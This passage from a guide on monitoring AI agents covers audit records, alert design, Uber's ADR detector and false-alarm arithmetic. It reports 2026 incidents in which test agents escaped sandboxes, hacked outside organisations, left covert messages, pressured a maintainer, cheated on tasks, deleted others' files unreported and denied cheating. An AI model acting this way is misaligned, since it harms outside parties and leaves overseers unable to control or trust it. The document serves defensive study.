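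| Record | For the $400 refund | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Resolve ticket 812", with the time and the account that sent it | Whether anyone at the shop asked for the refund |
| Data the agent read | The full text of the ticket and the order record | Whether the amount came from an attacker's text or from a misreading |
| Tool calls | Every lookup, email and refund, with arguments and results | What else the agent did, such as emailing out an order history |
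| Permissions used | The token that the refund service accepted, and its limits | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
| Versions | The agent, model, prompt and tools in use that day | Whether a recent change caused the problem |
| Approvals | None, because the shop required approval only above $500 | Whether a person agreed to the refund, and what they saw |

All records should carry the same session number so that the investigator can put them in order. The data the agent read takes up the most space and often contains personal details, but without it the investigator can't tell an injection from a mistake.

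### From records to alerts

A busy company can't have people read all of this, so it needs software to pick out the sessions worth checking. There are three main ways to do that.

Rules are the simplest way to monitor an agent. The shop could raise an alert whenever a refund exceeds the order's price or an email goes to anyone except the ticket's sender. Rules need few resources and are easy to explain, but they catch only problems that someone anticipated.

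A behavioural baseline is a record of what an agent normally does. If the support agent usually opens one or two customer records per ticket, a session that opens 40 should raise an alert, even if no rule forbids it. But baselines also produce alerts whenever the work changes, for example during a sale, and they miss harmful actions that look ordinary, such as an improper $400 refund at a shop that regularly refunds $400 ovens.

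A model-based reviewer reads the session and judges whether the agent's actions fit the request. It can catch mismatches that no rule covers, but it costs more to run, can make mistakes, and may be misled by text an attacker has placed in the session. A model's written reasoning has become less reliable for monitoring, so the reviewer should rely mainly on what the agent read and did.

### ADR, Uber's detection system

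The most detailed public account of such monitoring comes from Uber. *ADR* (Agentic AI Detection and Response; Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the coding assistants on the company's MacBooks.

Ordinary security software on a laptop can record that a program wrote a file, but not what the user had asked for. ADR's sensor reads the user's request from the session files that the assistants save. It links each user's prompts to the agent's reasoning, its MCP tool calls and their results, and it lists the MCP servers and software packages installed on the machine. It runs once an hour and takes about a fifth of a second.

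Li and colleagues chose a sensor over a gateway because a gateway can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. The drawback is delay, since a sensor that reports hourly can help explain a harmful action but usually reports too late to prevent it.

The records then go through two stages:

1. A fast model screens every event and passes on anything that isn't clearly harmless.
2. A slower reasoning agent investigates what remains. It can read the source code of the tool involved, look up known attack methods and check the company's policies.

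Before deployment, Uber also used AI agents to invent attacks on the system. They ran each attack in a sandbox and scored it by multiplying measures of how far it got, how harmless it looked, and how much damage it could do, with the damage measure raised to the power 1.2 to give it extra weight. The highest-scoring attacks became the starting point for the next round, and the lessons went into the reasoning agent's reference library.

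### ADR's results on test cases

Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench to measure detection, using 302 tasks that involve 133 MCP servers. The agent does something malicious or breaks company policy in 42 of the tasks, and the other 260 are harmless.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 |
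| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 |

ADR did far better than the other three, though its designers also wrote the benchmark, and it still missed a third of the attacks. It caught only one of the five that abused an agent's permissions, which is worrying because loose access contributed to many of the real losses of 2025 and 2026. On AgentDojo, it caught all 38 prompt injections and raised three false alarms in 55 harmless tasks.

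The fast first stage saves money, but ADR catches fewer attacks with it. When the researchers sent every event straight to the reasoning agent, ADR caught about 80% of the attacks instead of 67%, but it raised two false alarms and cost 29% more. Source code was the most useful evidence. Without it, detection fell to 57%, while removing the policy check made almost no difference.

ADR raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, but at 95% confidence its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.1%. Uber's agents run more than 10,000 sessions a day, so a rate that high would produce over 100 false alarms a day.

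### ADR in use at Uber

ADR ran for more than ten months and reached over 7,200 machines. Of the sessions it sent to human analysts, 34% were genuine problems and 17% were real but harmless, mostly tests of Uber's defences by its own security staff. The remaining 49% were false alarms, often long sessions in which an agent worked through a large body of code.

Most of the genuine problems were exposed credentials. ADR detected hundreds of passwords, keys and similar secrets that had left the company's network by accident. The alerts came faster than people could review them, and by the time an analyst saw one, the secret had already leaked.

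Uber therefore added a check that runs before a prompt reaches the assistant. It looks for text with the pattern or randomness of a credential, and can block the prompt. Of the 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials. The check uses no language model, but it solved the most common problem better than the elaborate detector because it acts before the assistant receives the credential. It wouldn't recognise an attack that has no fixed pattern.

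ADR's deployment at Uber shows that a large company can run this kind of monitoring and use it to find real problems. The total number of attacks is unknown, so nobody knows how many ADR missed or how much of the harm it catches.

The records are also a risk, because they contain whatever employees typed and whatever their agents read. Uber removes secrets from the records where it can, allows only security staff to access them, and keeps them for 13 months.

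### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

About half of ADR's alerts in real use were false, even though it had raised no false alarms on its benchmark. One reason is that attacks made up 14% of the benchmark but are extremely rare in real use.

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, ten of them malicious. If Uber's sessions involve as many calls as the tasks in ADR-Bench, about 28 each, Uber would reach a million in less than four days. A detector catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

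- Real attacks flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about a month of full-time work to find nine or ten attacks. Well before then, most people would start closing alerts without reading them.

Even if the detector caught every attack, it would find at most one more, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 useless alerts. A vendor that advertises 95% detection without giving a false-alarm rate has left out the more important number.

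Staged review is the usual way to cut false alarms. Suppose a slower reviewer examines all 1,010 alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 98% of the false ones. People receive about 29 alerts, of which eight or nine are real, and can investigate each one properly. The second stage also wrongly dismisses about one real attack.

This assumes that the two stages make different mistakes, which is less likely if both are language models reading the same text.

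### Suspension and rollback

Even a correct alert can't prevent harm if the agent finishes the job before anyone reads it. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill was spending at least $25,000 every half hour. Automatic suspension removes the wait for a person to respond, but with 1,000 false alarms per million calls, an agent that stopped at every alert would get little work done.

The response should therefore depend on how reliable the alert is and how fast the harm could grow. For a doubtful refund, the shop could hold that one payment and let the agent continue with other tickets. If several suspicious refunds went to the same account, the shop could switch off the refund tool. A clear sign of hijacking, such as an attempt to email another customer's order history, would justify stopping the agent, revoking its tokens and passing its open tickets to staff. The shop should save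 the session before shutting anything down, or it will lose the evidence.

Rollback means returning systems to the state they were in before the agent acted. It works only if the company recorded that state, for example by saving the old value of each changed record, and if it covers everything the agent changed. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by repeatedly acting on it. Undoing only the last action would leave the earlier ones in place.

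### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Monitoring also has to catch agents that nobody has deceived, like the Replit agent that deleted a user's production database. The website *Reward Hacking in the Wild* has collected 3,607 public complaints from people whose agents misbehaved. According to the site's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, 43% involved an overeager agent, 17% a destructive action and 7% unauthorised access. About four in five caused either no real damage or a loss that the user could recover, while 121 caused severe harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them. They show the kinds of things that go wrong, but people rarely post about an agent that behaved, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

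*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller and stricter catalogue that includes only cases where an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of its 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive.

The most serious cases came from AI developers' own tests. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against outside organisations or people.

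### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it through weaknesses in a shared service for installing software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they obtained limited private data there and compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

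OpenAI gives several causes. Some tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating, and the agents rarely gave up. They also found ways to leave each other messages, although most were meant to work alone. Some dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead.

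OpenAI had also left out protections its customers get. In its later experiments, the instructions and software used in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

For a company setting up monitoring, the most useful part of OpenAI's technical report is its account of the warnings:

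| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board and the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the shared service failed | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and fixed flaws; testing resumed on 7 July |
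| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of identities | Staff stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after three of these four warnings. The larger failure was in deciding what an alert meant and who could stop the test, though better detection would also have helped.

The clean-up shows how much a rollback can involve. In the first hours of 20 July alone, staff shut down six workloads that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They then rebuilt the compromised cluster. The repair in early July had been less thorough, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

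OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and now monitors tool-using training and tests of its most capable models. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it's false. That reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued by default. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That's plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitors since the incident, and a new kind of failure would be harder to catch.

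### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

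In these incidents, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the test environment, the connection was open, so the models did not have to break out. They mistook real companies for part of the exercise. One model realised that its target was real and continued, one considered the possibility but rejected it, and the newest stopped. Three incidents are only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

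The earliest of these runs dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. The two affected organisations it could initially reach hadn't noticed anything either. The records had existed for months, but nobody had checked them for this kind of activity. Anthropic concluded that it should have checked every route to the internet beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran, and told the models which systems they were allowed to access.

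Meta's case was similar. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta didn't name the model, but press reports identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

### Ten of 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

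AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The overall rate was 8%, but it differed widely between models. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the other 44. The runs weren't independent, though. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

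AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' safety filters turned off, to measure what the models could do at their most capable. AISI also lists other causes that an ordinary company could easily repeat. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI had also judged open internet access safe with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough.

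General security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the system. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. It is now limiting internet access, checking that each task can be solved in the intended way, and adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

In both OpenAI's and AISI's cases, agents built on what other agents had left for them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) examined this effect in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on shared tasks and could cheat to pass an automatic check. When they had no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

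Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% compared with 32%).

When an agent misbehaves, companies should therefore suspend it and remove its work from any notes, tickets or code that other agents read. If the shop's agent has saved a note about closing complaints faster by refunding without checking, marking the note "rejected" may not stop the next agent from following it.

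### How far the tests apply to business agents

The summer's incidents don't show how often agents in ordinary business use will attack other companies, because the developers had asked the models to break into systems, removed many of the usual safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, let some agents work far longer than its products allow. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein said they didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

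In September, AISI ran similar tests in full simulation, where nothing could reach a real system. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), says that this model took unauthorised action more often than two earlier OpenAI models, again with safety filters off. The same month, it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, according to O'Flaherty's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (2026).

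The causes apply to business use more than the rates do. Companies also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, leave connections open by mistake, and assume an agent knows what is off limits. A support agent told to resolve every ticket may get one it has no permitted way to resolve. It needs an acceptable way to give up, such as passing the ticket to a person without lowering its score.

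### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on everyday tasks. Its December 2026 results give the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

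Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
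| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In 1,000 tasks like these, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about eight times and Gemini 3.8 Flash more than 600 times, so the choice of model clearly matters. The rate in a company's work could be much lower or higher, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating, and the 25 behind these averages may not resemble that work.

A low score also doesn't mean a model will avoid other kinds of overstepping. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line as the one that cheated least on this benchmark, did worse than its predecessors in AISI's simulated attacks. The versions and tests differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a good result on one benchmark isn't a sufficient reason for a company to loosen an agent's permissions.

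Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the models failed to acknowledge the cheating, and when a user challenged them, they said it was wrong less than half the time. The company has to check the result itself, including any effects beyond what the agent was asked to do. For the storage task, that means confirming that the space is free and that every other team's files are still there.
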